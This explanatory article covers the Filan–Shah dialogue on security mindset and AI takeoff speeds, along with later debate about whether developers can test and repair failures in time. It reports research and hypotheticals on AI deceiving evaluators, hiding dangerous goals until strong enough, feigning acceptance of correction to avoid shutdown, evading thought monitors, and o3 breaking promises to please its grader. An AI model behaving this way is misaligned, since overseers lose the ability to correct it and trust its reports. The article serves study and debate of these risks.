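# "Security Mindset and Takeoff Speeds": Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah on whether AI failures can be fixed as they appear

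## The 2018 conversation and its two central ideas

"Security Mindset and Takeoff Speeds" is a dialogue about AI alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence that does what its designers intend. Daniel Filan posted it on 27 October 2020 on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted debate about AI risk. It is a stylized record of a 2018 conversation between Filan and Rohin Shah, when both were graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The two disagreed about how much rigour alignment requires. Shah expected developers to find and fix most failures as AI improved in small steps. Filan thought developers must design AI from the start as if something were searching for its flaws.

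Shah took notes during the conversation, and Filan led the work of turning them into a post. In the introduction, Filan warns that the post may not accurately reproduce the wording or even the order of topics, and that the points may not be original to either speaker. The opinions are the ones they held in 2018, so the forecasts start from that year, and the dialogue does not show what either of them believed in 2020 or believes now. Filan has since become the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI research whose episodes include *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), and Shah went on to do technical safety work at Google DeepMind.

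The talk grew out of a remark Shah made about their colleagues. Researchers at CHAI, and in alignment more broadly, fell into two camps. One wanted an axiomatic theory of artificial intelligence and solid theorems about the systems people were likely to build. Its members were wary of expecting safe behaviour without a formal proof, and they wanted to start worrying about a problem as soon as someone had a story for why it would arise. Filan belonged to this camp, whose attitude he and Shah called "security mindset". Shah sided with the other camp, which asked what extra machinery an aligned AI would need and tried to build it for the systems of the time. Its members preferred to put engineering effort into detecting problems, and to fix a problem once it had appeared and they knew more about it. *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the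 future of AI, describes him as holding a similar position. He had more faith than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of the theoretical approach, that researchers would fix problems as they came up, and less faith in anyone's ability to write safety proofs.

In an earlier conversation, Shah had said that security mindset matters less if the power of AI grows gradually over several years than if it jumps after a conceptual breakthrough. Filan had recently come to agree with two posts arguing that gradual growth was more likely. If Shah was right, Filan therefore had reason to care less about the kind of research he favoured. He was unsure, and booked a separate meeting to discuss it.

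### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

The phrase "security mindset" comes from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrated it with a story about a toy ant farm, quoted on LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page. The box contained no ants, only a card to fill in with an address where the company would send them. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. In two fictional dialogues from November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that noticing such vulnerabilities is useful but is only the easier half of the skill.

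In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one directly. Coral adds that the same problem arises whenever some process selects for the rare bad cases instead of finding them by chance, even if nothing hostile is involved. The idea can therefore carry over to AI, where training or the system's own search for solutions might do the selecting.

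Coral's main example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia imagines an intruder reading the file, and so moves it to a protected part of the disk. Amber proposes encrypting it as well. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is also on the machine, where an intruder can steal it. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, because the thefts are not independent. Someone who has found a way to bypass the protections and read the disk directly can probably read all seven keys.

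The better solution is for the computer to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored value. An intruder who copies the file still has nothing that the login screen will accept. Weak passwords remain a danger, and Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence. But the case for the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. Ordinary paranoia means blocking the attacks one can think of, while security mindset means also looking for assumptions that the argument could do without.

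The remaining assumptions must be plain enough to check. Coral replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with the factual claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. An attacker then has less than a one in a thousand chance of guessing a password. The limit on guesses can be broken down further. If the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and an attacker keeps going for under a month on fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections, they can make fewer than 800 billion guesses.

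Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the speed of AI progress a year or less before Filan and Shah did. Someone had told him that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was unlikely to gain power overnight. He replied, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!" A better design would measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the change, whether that change took a year or a millisecond. The argument for its safety would then not depend on speed, just as the argument for password security no longer depended on keeping the password file secret. On this view, a design that is safe only if progress is slow is already a bad design, so Shah's conditional claim has the wrong starting point.

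Yudkowsky did allow an exception for software that can destroy nothing important. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral insists that nobody can add robustness to finished software, and says that building it into a novel project adds two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, as a very optimistic minimum. Yet she accepts that when the software can do no serious damage, fixing bugs as they appear is a sensible use of limited resources. Shah is in effect betting that gradual progress will keep AI within that exception for long enough, because each new system will be only a little more capable than the last and its first failures will do little harm.

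Filan notes that the dialogue uses "security mindset" in a somewhat different sense from the essay he links. The main difference from Yudkowsky's dialogues is that it puts more weight on axioms and proof. Yudkowsky wanted mathematics where he could get it but did not require proof. *AI safety mindset*, on Arbital, an online reference site to which he contributed, gives the example of cryptography, where people rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers although nobody has proved it. They have mathematical reasons to think it is hard, and reasons of that kind have sometimes been reliable. Appeals to sheer complexity have a worse record. The designers of the German Enigma machine added a reflector that put each letter through more transpositions, but it also meant that no letter could ever stand for itself, which helped codebreakers. Doubts about whether anyone can prove an AI safe in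 time are therefore a stronger objection to Filan's version in the 2018 argument than to Yudkowsky's, because a simple design resting on a few well-supported assumptions could meet Yudkowsky's standard without a theorem.

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" means AI going from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In the dialogue, a slow takeoff means that AI's power increases gradually, perhaps exponentially, over multiple years. In a fast takeoff, AI gains a huge amount of power rather suddenly, for instance because its designers make a conceptual breakthrough.

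Other writers have defined takeoff speeds differently. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used economic growth instead in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

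If world output starts at 100 and grows by about 19 percent a year, it reaches 119, 141, 168 and then 200, doubling in four years. If growth then speeds up to 40, 60 and finally 100 percent a year, output reaches 280, 448 and 896. The first one-year doubling comes in year seven, well after a four-year doubling has finished, so this is a slow takeoff. If output instead grows by 3 percent a year, reaching 113 after four years, and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. The definition needs the word "complete" because any four-year stretch that includes the fifth year also contains a doubling. Without the requirement that the longer period end first, every takeoff in a growing economy would count as slow.

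Christiano expected the gradual path because, he argued, a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a very good one. If both premises hold, weaker systems will have transformed the world before the strongest arrive. He thought the historical record favoured this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

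Filan does not give the titles of the two posts that persuaded him. Likely candidates are Christiano's essay and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which appeared a day earlier. The AI Impacts post measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for example, jumped by a little over five years' worth in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years' worth seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified around five of them. It considered arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, but left the question open. One such argument is that developers could copy a finished AGI onto vast numbers of machines at once. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of a new audio player, whose copies merely replace slightly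 worse players that were already everywhere.

Yudkowsky dissented most strongly. In his comments on the essay, which open Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he granted that every powerful AI will have precursors but denied that they must have had a comparable effect. He pointed out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aircraft that flew slightly more slowly, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example, arguing that evolution was not trying to make apes useful, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows how a small change in design can produce many abilities together. He also rejected world output as a measure. He thought it most likely that growth would stay near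 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, without any acceleration ever appearing in the statistics.

Christiano's answer about chimpanzees supports gradual progress in whatever developers are working to improve, but he conceded in the same passage that features nobody is optimizing change rapidly all the time. Developers do work to make AI useful to customers, so usefulness should improve gradually. The ability to deceive testers or break out of a computer system matters most for safety, and it might change rapidly. Smooth growth in economic value is therefore weaker evidence for Shah's purposes than it first appears.

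A "slow" takeoff could still come soon and move quickly. If the world economy doubled in four years, it would be growing faster than at any time in modern history, and Bostrom's scheme would class a takeoff of a few years as moderate. Tom Davidson, who later modelled the gradual scenario for Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

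A gradual takeoff may even begin sooner. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that in a smooth takeoff AI helps build better AI from early on, which brings later advances forward. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Christiano had likewise written that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the date of this arrival is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today. Both can be right, because how gradual a takeoff is does not determine when it starts.

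The vocabulary also makes it easy to slip from "takeoff is slow" to "alignment is easier" without an argument, as Larsen points out in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. Christiano avoided this mistake. He expected a slow takeoff to give researchers some time to experiment and governments some time to react, but only over a few years, and he warned that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance. Shah and Filan met to examine the missing step by asking whether gradual growth in AI's abilities makes its failures visible and repairable in time.

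## Whether developers can test, notice and repair failures in time

Filan's first worry was that any AI better than people at mathematics or engineering must do some optimizing of its own. It might search for structures that do not fall down, or for ways to organize its computation so that it finds proofs efficiently. This search does not aim to make the AI behave as predictably as possible, and it could plausibly work against the designers. Filan thought this was exactly when people need security mindset.

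Optimizing is different from optimizing adversarially. If designers use a program to find the lightest bridge that can carry a given load, but leave wind out of the requirements, the program will tend to find a bridge that wind would knock down, because resisting wind requires extra weight. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes this kind of selection for rare bad cases without hostility. An AI might also search for ways around the designers themselves, depending on what it is trying to achieve.

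Shah agreed that security mindset is appropriate when something is optimizing adversarially, and that more security mindset makes a system safer at a given level of ability. But he did not think anyone had time to prove a system aligned to that standard before the first prepotent AI, meaning AI that could transform the world in ways people could not stop or reverse. He preferred to build AI that correctly infers what people intend, which might then help with the harder problems. Filan was more hopeful about how much time there was, but his position did not depend much on that. They disagreed more sharply about whether developers could manage with less rigour.

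### Shah's test-and-fix argument

Shah argued that in a slow takeoff, developers can test each new AI, monitor its thoughts, confine it to a restricted environment ("boxing") and deliberately try to make it misbehave ("red-teaming"). Their tests may still miss a dangerous ability, but the first system to have it will be the weakest possible system with that ability, so it will do only very minor damage. Developers will notice, switch it off, write a test for the ability and fix the problem.

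Gradual progress limits how far the first dangerous system can exceed the threshold for danger. Suppose that an ability becomes dangerous at 50 points on a hypothetical scale, and that each system scores at most 2 points more than the one before. The first dangerous system then scores less than 52, so it can do little damage if damage rises steadily with the score. If a single step could be as large as 40 points, the first dangerous system might score almost 90.

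For the argument to hold, besides progress coming in small steps, the weak system must reveal the ability, the harm at that level must be small, developers must find the real cause, and their repair must keep working as systems get stronger.

Harm can rise suddenly. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post about whether AI catastrophe requires a sudden jump, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched when rubber seals in one of its boosters were too cold. Such a seal either keeps the hot gas in or lets it out, so a small change in temperature can make the difference between a normal flight and an explosion.

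In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah cited fairness as an example of researchers taking a problem seriously instead of merely hiding the symptoms. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers studied the problem extensively, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. His interviewer, Asya Bergal, suggested that developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error on unfamiliar data. Shah thought that an AI deliberately hiding information would prompt an investigation, but conceded that he had no particular argument that the mistake could not happen. Fairness is also an easier case than deception, since a biased system does not try to look unbiased.

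Repairs also take time. Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, explained why in an interview recorded in December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running fast, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can adjust filters outside the model more quickly, but filters do not solve every problem.

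Even a gradual takeoff can be quick. Shah expects that if AI begins to speed up AI research, its abilities will still grow smoothly relative to the computing power and labour put in, but very quickly in calendar time. He thinks the same AI could speed up alignment research to a similar degree if companies devote computing power to it. Otherwise, even if AI improves in small steps, developers might not have enough time between them to repair failures.

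### Gradual ability without gradual behaviour

The most difficult requirement is that the weak system reveal its ability. Suppose an AI has a goal its developers would remove if they knew about it, and it expects them to test it. On the invented scale, it could do harm from 50 points upwards, but it behaves well until it reaches 90, where it expects to succeed. Developers then see the first failure at 90 or slightly above. Cutting the largest step from 2 points to a tenth of a point does not help, because the AI still waits until 90. Small steps limit how strong an AI can be when it first gains a dangerous ability, but the damage depends on how strong it is when it first uses that ability.

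MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay arguing that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, relies heavily on this possibility. MIRI argues that even fairly dim people can behave well until they have a chance to seize power, so a superintelligence certainly could. Giving a candidate for high office power in a board game doesn't show whether they would abuse real power if they know they are being watched. One commenter on the essay imagines a satellite with separate software for "test mode" and "launch mode", and a rule that engineers may run the launch software only in space. Even after years of successful tests, the engineers would be unsure what would happen after launch.

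Shah now makes a related distinction between a model's abilities and its inclination to do harm. He told 80,000 Hours that ability is unlikely to leap unexpectedly from one model to the next. Google DeepMind therefore sets its warning thresholds some way below the level it considers dangerous, and can rely on tests of the previous model or tests from a month earlier. But a model's inclination to do harm could change a lot between versions, because it depends on details of late training, where small changes can have large effects. If the case for a model's safety rests on its good behaviour, he thinks developers must test that model itself before release. In 2018 he had mentioned only dangerous abilities, for which the argument from small steps works much better.

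He answers the concern about the waiting AI by arguing that the first systems to attempt deception should be bad at it. In 2019 he thought that if misaligned AI ever caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had seen such deception earlier in a less harmful case. Early results fit this prediction. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, described an AI that received secret instructions in training, hid them during evaluations, and reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview model later that year.

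MIRI cites both results and draws a different lesson from them. It argues that some observers see the first AIs try to deceive their evaluators and do it badly, and conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless. Shah discounts many such examples. After looking into the details, he thinks some of the models were playing an evil AI from science fiction, and others were protecting a value their developers might well share, such as refusing to help with harm. He may be right about each case, but his method depends on developers learning from clumsy early failures, and they will learn less if they classify most of those failures as something other than the real problem.

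### Whether testing needs security mindset

Filan's more basic objection to relying on tests was that developers must decide what to test for and write tests that rule out the property they fear. He thought this called for security mindset, or at least ordinary paranoia, because the AI may be optimizing to pass the test. The developers may be too, since they try many designs and keep the ones that pass.

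Developers who search through many designs can greatly increase the chance that an unsafe one passes a test. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of unsafe designs. If a team submits one unsafe design, it has a 1 percent chance of passing. If the team submits 200 unsafe designs, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A pass is then much weaker evidence of safety, even though the team has not tried to cheat and the test is as accurate as before.

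Shah found both reasons solid. This was a substantial concession, since testing is central to his method. He could still deny that every part of an AI needs a rigorous argument behind it, but the tests would need much of the thinking that Filan wanted.

Even a test of ability can be hard to interpret. In a recent Google DeepMind cybersecurity evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal by an easier route than the designers had intended, so its success did not show whether it could have completed the harder task. Experts judged that it probably could, and the company counted the result as a success, which made the model look more dangerous. Shah did not regard this as cheating and said he would have taken the same route. A score can therefore be ambiguous even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

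Shah was less convinced by Filan's remaining reason, about monitoring an AI's thoughts. Filan found the idea exciting because it might catch adversarial optimization early, but he did not see how anyone without security mindset could be sure they had done it adequately. Shah replied that someone who could read another person's mind all the time, as in popular fiction, would surely need only informal reasoning to notice a plan to take over the world.

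According to the dialogue, Filan answered a slightly different question. He supposed that the mind reader could hear only a person's inner speech. Stalin's inner speech might have been full of serving his country and helping the workers of the world, with very little about increasing his own power or punishing people who disagreed with him. Filan added that security mindset was mainly needed earlier, when looking at a brain and working out that it contains inner speech with useful information.

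Current language models make the comparison less far-fetched, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers built the procedure that produces this text, so they do not have to search for it inside the model. Shah told 80,000 Hours that there are good reasons to expect the text to contain real information. Most of today's models are transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back. Shah calls the number of reasoning steps a model can take without writing anything down its "opaque serial depth", and in a transformer that number is small. On a task that needs many steps in sequence, the model therefore has to use its written reasoning as working memory. He expects this to last for some time because the chips that train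 these models are efficient only when they do many calculations in parallel.

People might still be unable to understand the text. Shah doubts that training will soon produce a private language, because models first learn to reason from an enormous amount of human writing, and later training by trial and error is much less efficient. He cites work by Neel Nanda and others, who found that much of this later training teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it has already learned. Shah's median guess was that monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years. He expects it to stop working eventually and says that no theorem guarantees it will work until then.

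This is a good answer to Filan's doubt about finding the inner speech, but only a partial answer to the example of Stalin. If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning must appear in the text. A motive need not appear, because holding a goal may not require a long sequence of steps, and a model can write out how to do something without writing why. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a difficult problem than of its goals.

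Repairs can also make monitoring less reliable. MIRI warns that if developers reject candidate AIs whose thoughts look dangerous, they may drive such thoughts "underground" and make later warning signs harder to detect. This is the same problem as with the 200 designs, except that the test is now the thought monitor. Shah's method uses monitoring to notice failures and training to fix them. The more directly the training depends on the monitor's reports, the weaker a clean report is as evidence that the AI is safe.

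### Shah's later estimates

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah guessed there was roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even without further intervention by longtermists, who give special weight to the distant future. He called the number extremely rough, and it did not account for other researchers' opinions. It also covered only the risk from AI that pursues goals people do not share.

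His main reason for optimism was that he expected a gradual takeoff. He also expected more powerful AI to use concepts closer to human ones, which would make it easier to understand, and he doubted that real systems would divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it. If he had believed that AI would go from below human level to far above it within a week, he would have put the chance of doom at around 70 percent or more, though he trusted that figure even less.

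In 2025 Shah still expected to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. But he granted that AI will at some point become able to take over, and that safety techniques must keep working past that point, even on an AI that knows where the point is and does nothing suspicious before it. He thought researchers could make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise an AI whose arguments people struggle to follow. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they were not yet capable enough to pose the problems that had first worried him.

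Shah also gave a reason to think that AIs would not lie in wait by default. Developers train models on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month at most. A model that learns to cheat on such tasks should aim for a high score within that period, which gives it little reason to plan a takeover. Shah admitted that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to longer ones, and that he knew of no argument to rule this out.

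### The first system that could take over

Shah and Yudkowsky had argued about this crossing point in November 2021. Yudkowsky described the approach as training in "weak-safe" domains, where the AI is not smart enough to do damage or to fool the people who judge its behaviour. He thought any task powerful enough to save the world would lie far outside those domains. On such tasks, he expected the AI to remain skilled at achieving goals but no longer be willing to accept correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He pointed out that teaching a robot to drive only blue cars does not mean it will drive red ones badly.

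Nate Soares of MIRI explained why good behaviour in a weak system is hard to interpret. A young AI might accept correction because it is built to do so. It might be pursuing good ends of its own that happen to agree with the correction. Or it might have some other goal and accept the correction to avoid risking a shutdown. Developers would see the same behaviour in all three cases, but only the first kind of AI would keep accepting corrections once it was strong enough to refuse them.

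Yudkowsky also doubted that noticing a problem would lead to a repair. He imagined researchers at DeepMind watching a system begin to manipulate people. They recognize the warning sign and know how to make it disappear, but they don't know how to fix the underlying problem. Meanwhile, it becomes easier for everyone else to build AGI. Shah agreed that this would be a bad position if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to avoid a race.

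Shah suspected that much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from two meanings of the claim that people must succeed on the first try. He accepted the first, that everyone dies if the first uncontrollable superintelligence is misaligned, but mostly rejected the second, that work on weaker, controllable systems reveals almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do reveal something. He gave the example of the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which failed to produce strong AI in a summer. The researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

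Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2025 in the comments on *The Problem*, this time assuming gradual progress. He used the analogy of a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. He argued that the city's experience with the baby dragon has to carry over correctly to the adult, whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, agreed that some risk is unavoidable but saw no argument that the experience would probably fail to carry over.

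Shlegeris distinguished the level of ability at which AIs begin to plot against people from the level at which they could win. If they start plotting well before they could win, developers can study the plotting and test remedies in systems too weak to succeed. If they start well after, people will have highly capable AIs that are not plotting and can help with alignment. The dangerous case is when the two levels are close together, and he knew of no strong reason to expect that. Another commenter objected that if plotting starts much earlier, remedies tested on weak AIs would still have to work on much stronger ones.

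Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they are not. Developers see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine another six. The last six surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail. He concluded that everyone would then be dead. A commenter replied that a sensible plan would have several safeguards, any one of which could be enough.

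If three safeguards each have an independent one-third chance of failing, and all three must work, the chance of survival is 8 in 27, or about 30 percent. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 26 in 27, or about 96 percent. But the second figure depends on independence, which the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's password example also lacked. An AI that can distinguish a test from a real opportunity might defeat several safeguards for the same reason. Shlegeris accepts that the crossing is dangerous because an AI may be working against its developers, and he aims to be confident before that point that it is not.

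## Whether to work on expected problems early, and what competition changes

Shah's plan of testing and repair assumes that researchers can safely wait for a failure before they study it. Filan thought some problems needed work years earlier, so the two also disagreed about what alignment researchers should be doing in 2018.

### Proofs or human intent

Filan was more hopeful than Shah that a proof of alignment could come in time, because he had seen five years of progress in Agent Foundations. This programme, begun at MIRI, seeks a mathematical theory of reasoning agents. One result, reflective oracles, lets an idealized agent reason consistently about other agents as powerful as itself, including agents that are reasoning about it. Another, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

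Both results concern idealized reasoners, and neither led to a safety proof for the neural networks that companies later built. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would prioritise policy and public communication. Its Agent Foundations team left that year to continue the work elsewhere. The record supports Shah on timing, although MIRI never concluded that less rigorous methods would be enough.

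Shah also doubted that such a theory would describe real systems. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that networks trained by trial and error learn many rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, and then just follow them. A theorem about ideal reasoners might barely apply to such networks.

He preferred work on teaching neural networks what people intend, a problem that already existed and that he thought researchers had some hope of solving. Companies did take this approach, and training on people's judgements of a model's answers became a standard method. One weakness of the method showed up in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

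### What early work is worth

Shah argued that many of the flaws people feared in superintelligence are failures of generalization, where an AI behaves well in training and testing but badly in the real world. He thought AI researchers already treated such failures rigorously enough, because otherwise their systems would not generalize from training data to test data.

Filan thought leading AI researchers had missed the problem of inner alignment failure, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. He said these researchers could see problems as they happened, but he had learned of this one before it happened, from the security-minded part of the alignment field. This felt to him like a crux.

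Shah replied that if inner alignment failures were a big problem, people would find out in about five years. He thought work on them before then was 10 to 20 percent as valuable as the same work done once there was a concrete example, so ten researcher-years spent early would achieve as much as one or two spent later. Filan was sceptical of the numbers, and Shah gave no calculation to support them.

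Some discount is reasonable, because early plans can turn out to be wrong. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people in his field had wanted to add more alignment research to models' training text so that the models could help with that research. Now they would rather filter it out, partly because a misaligned AI could use it to learn which safeguards to evade.

But researchers can't save their time for later, so the choice in 2018 was between inner alignment and some other problem, such as communicating human intent. Early work on inner alignment is the better choice only if a year of inner alignment work after the first concrete example would be worth more than 5 to 10 times a year spent on the other problem. That is possible for a problem that might cause human extinction. Shah told AI Impacts that if AGI came within two decades through roughly current techniques,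 there was about a 70 percent chance that it would be a "mesa optimizer", a trained system that does its own optimizing. Much of the worry about inner alignment concerns such systems.

Early work also matters more if little time is left after the first example. Suppose that only 20 people can usefully work on the problem, and that the example arrives after five years. Their 100 early researcher-years are worth 10 to 20 later ones. If dangerous AI follows ten years after the example, the later work comes to 200 researcher-years, and the early work adds only 5 to 10 percent. If it follows after one year, the later work comes to just 20 researcher-years, and the early work adds 50 to 100 percent. Shah's discount therefore depends on his forecast of a slow takeoff.

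Filan also believed that developers must get some things right from the beginning. His examples were Agent Foundations and the more theoretical parts of iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for using people assisted by AI to train stronger AI. Shah put off discussing which problems belonged in this group, but his later research includes a small illustration of Filan's point. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent became skilled, it usually cut them all down, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and because none grew back, it could never recover or learn from the mistake.

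### The forecast and the record

The first demonstrations came before 2023, which was five years after the conversation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, generally ignoring the coin and running to the end.

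This result weakens Shah's argument from ordinary generalization. The game generates new levels automatically, and its makers designed it to produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar levels. The agent's skills did carry over, which is why it could pursue the wrong goal competently.

Shah was right that a concrete example would make work easier. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. But they could fix this because they knew which feature of the training had caused the agent's mistake. Shah and colleagues later described anticipating every kind of variety that training should include as a core difficulty.

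The history of the experiments supports Filan. Langosco and colleagues wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on this kind of failure, and two of their tests came from ideas that Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, published in 2020 and Matthew Barnett published in 2019. Shah estimated that having a concrete example would make work on the problem five to ten times as valuable. His estimate leaves out a benefit of early work, which is that it partly led to the example.

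Shah and colleagues then added to this evidence with an experiment in a simulated world built by other researchers. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. The team replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and steadily lost points, although it could see its own score and nobody had designed it to fail this way.

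Shah and colleagues also discussed InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model might have learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right. They also warned that they had deliberately designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. By 2022 Shah had his concrete examples, but they did not show whether inner alignment was a big problem.

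The concern has since become mainstream, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the ways AI can become misaligned. More recent experiments test when it occurs and whether later training removes it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. They trained most of the agents on one object and then another, such as a blue ring and then a red cross. After training, every agent chose between two objects in 276 different pairings. Agents often still preferred the first object's shape or colour after the second stage, even when the second object did not share it. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

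If large models behave like this, a developer who corrects a goal late in training may leave part of the old one in place, which is a reason to get goals right early. However, these were tiny networks in a toy world. The results also offer Shah some hope, because Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes from its training history.

The best evidence from a large model concerns "reward-seeking", which means acting on beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, will reward. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They trained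 two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. To check the method, the researchers had trained versions of another model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the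 method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

The o3 versions came from a training run aimed at ability, without safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. It is also debatable whether this is an inner alignment failure. If the grader was accurate and the model still learned to aim for high grades, the case fits Shah and colleagues' definition, but if the grader rewarded the wrong behaviour, they would attribute the failure to the reward.

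The o3 results fit Shah's view that training on short tasks teaches models to seek reward, not to plan a takeover. But a model might also try to satisfy the grader in order to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure cannot distinguish these motives. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, raise a doubt similar to Shah's, that tests for scheming may produce behaviour that does not occur in real use.

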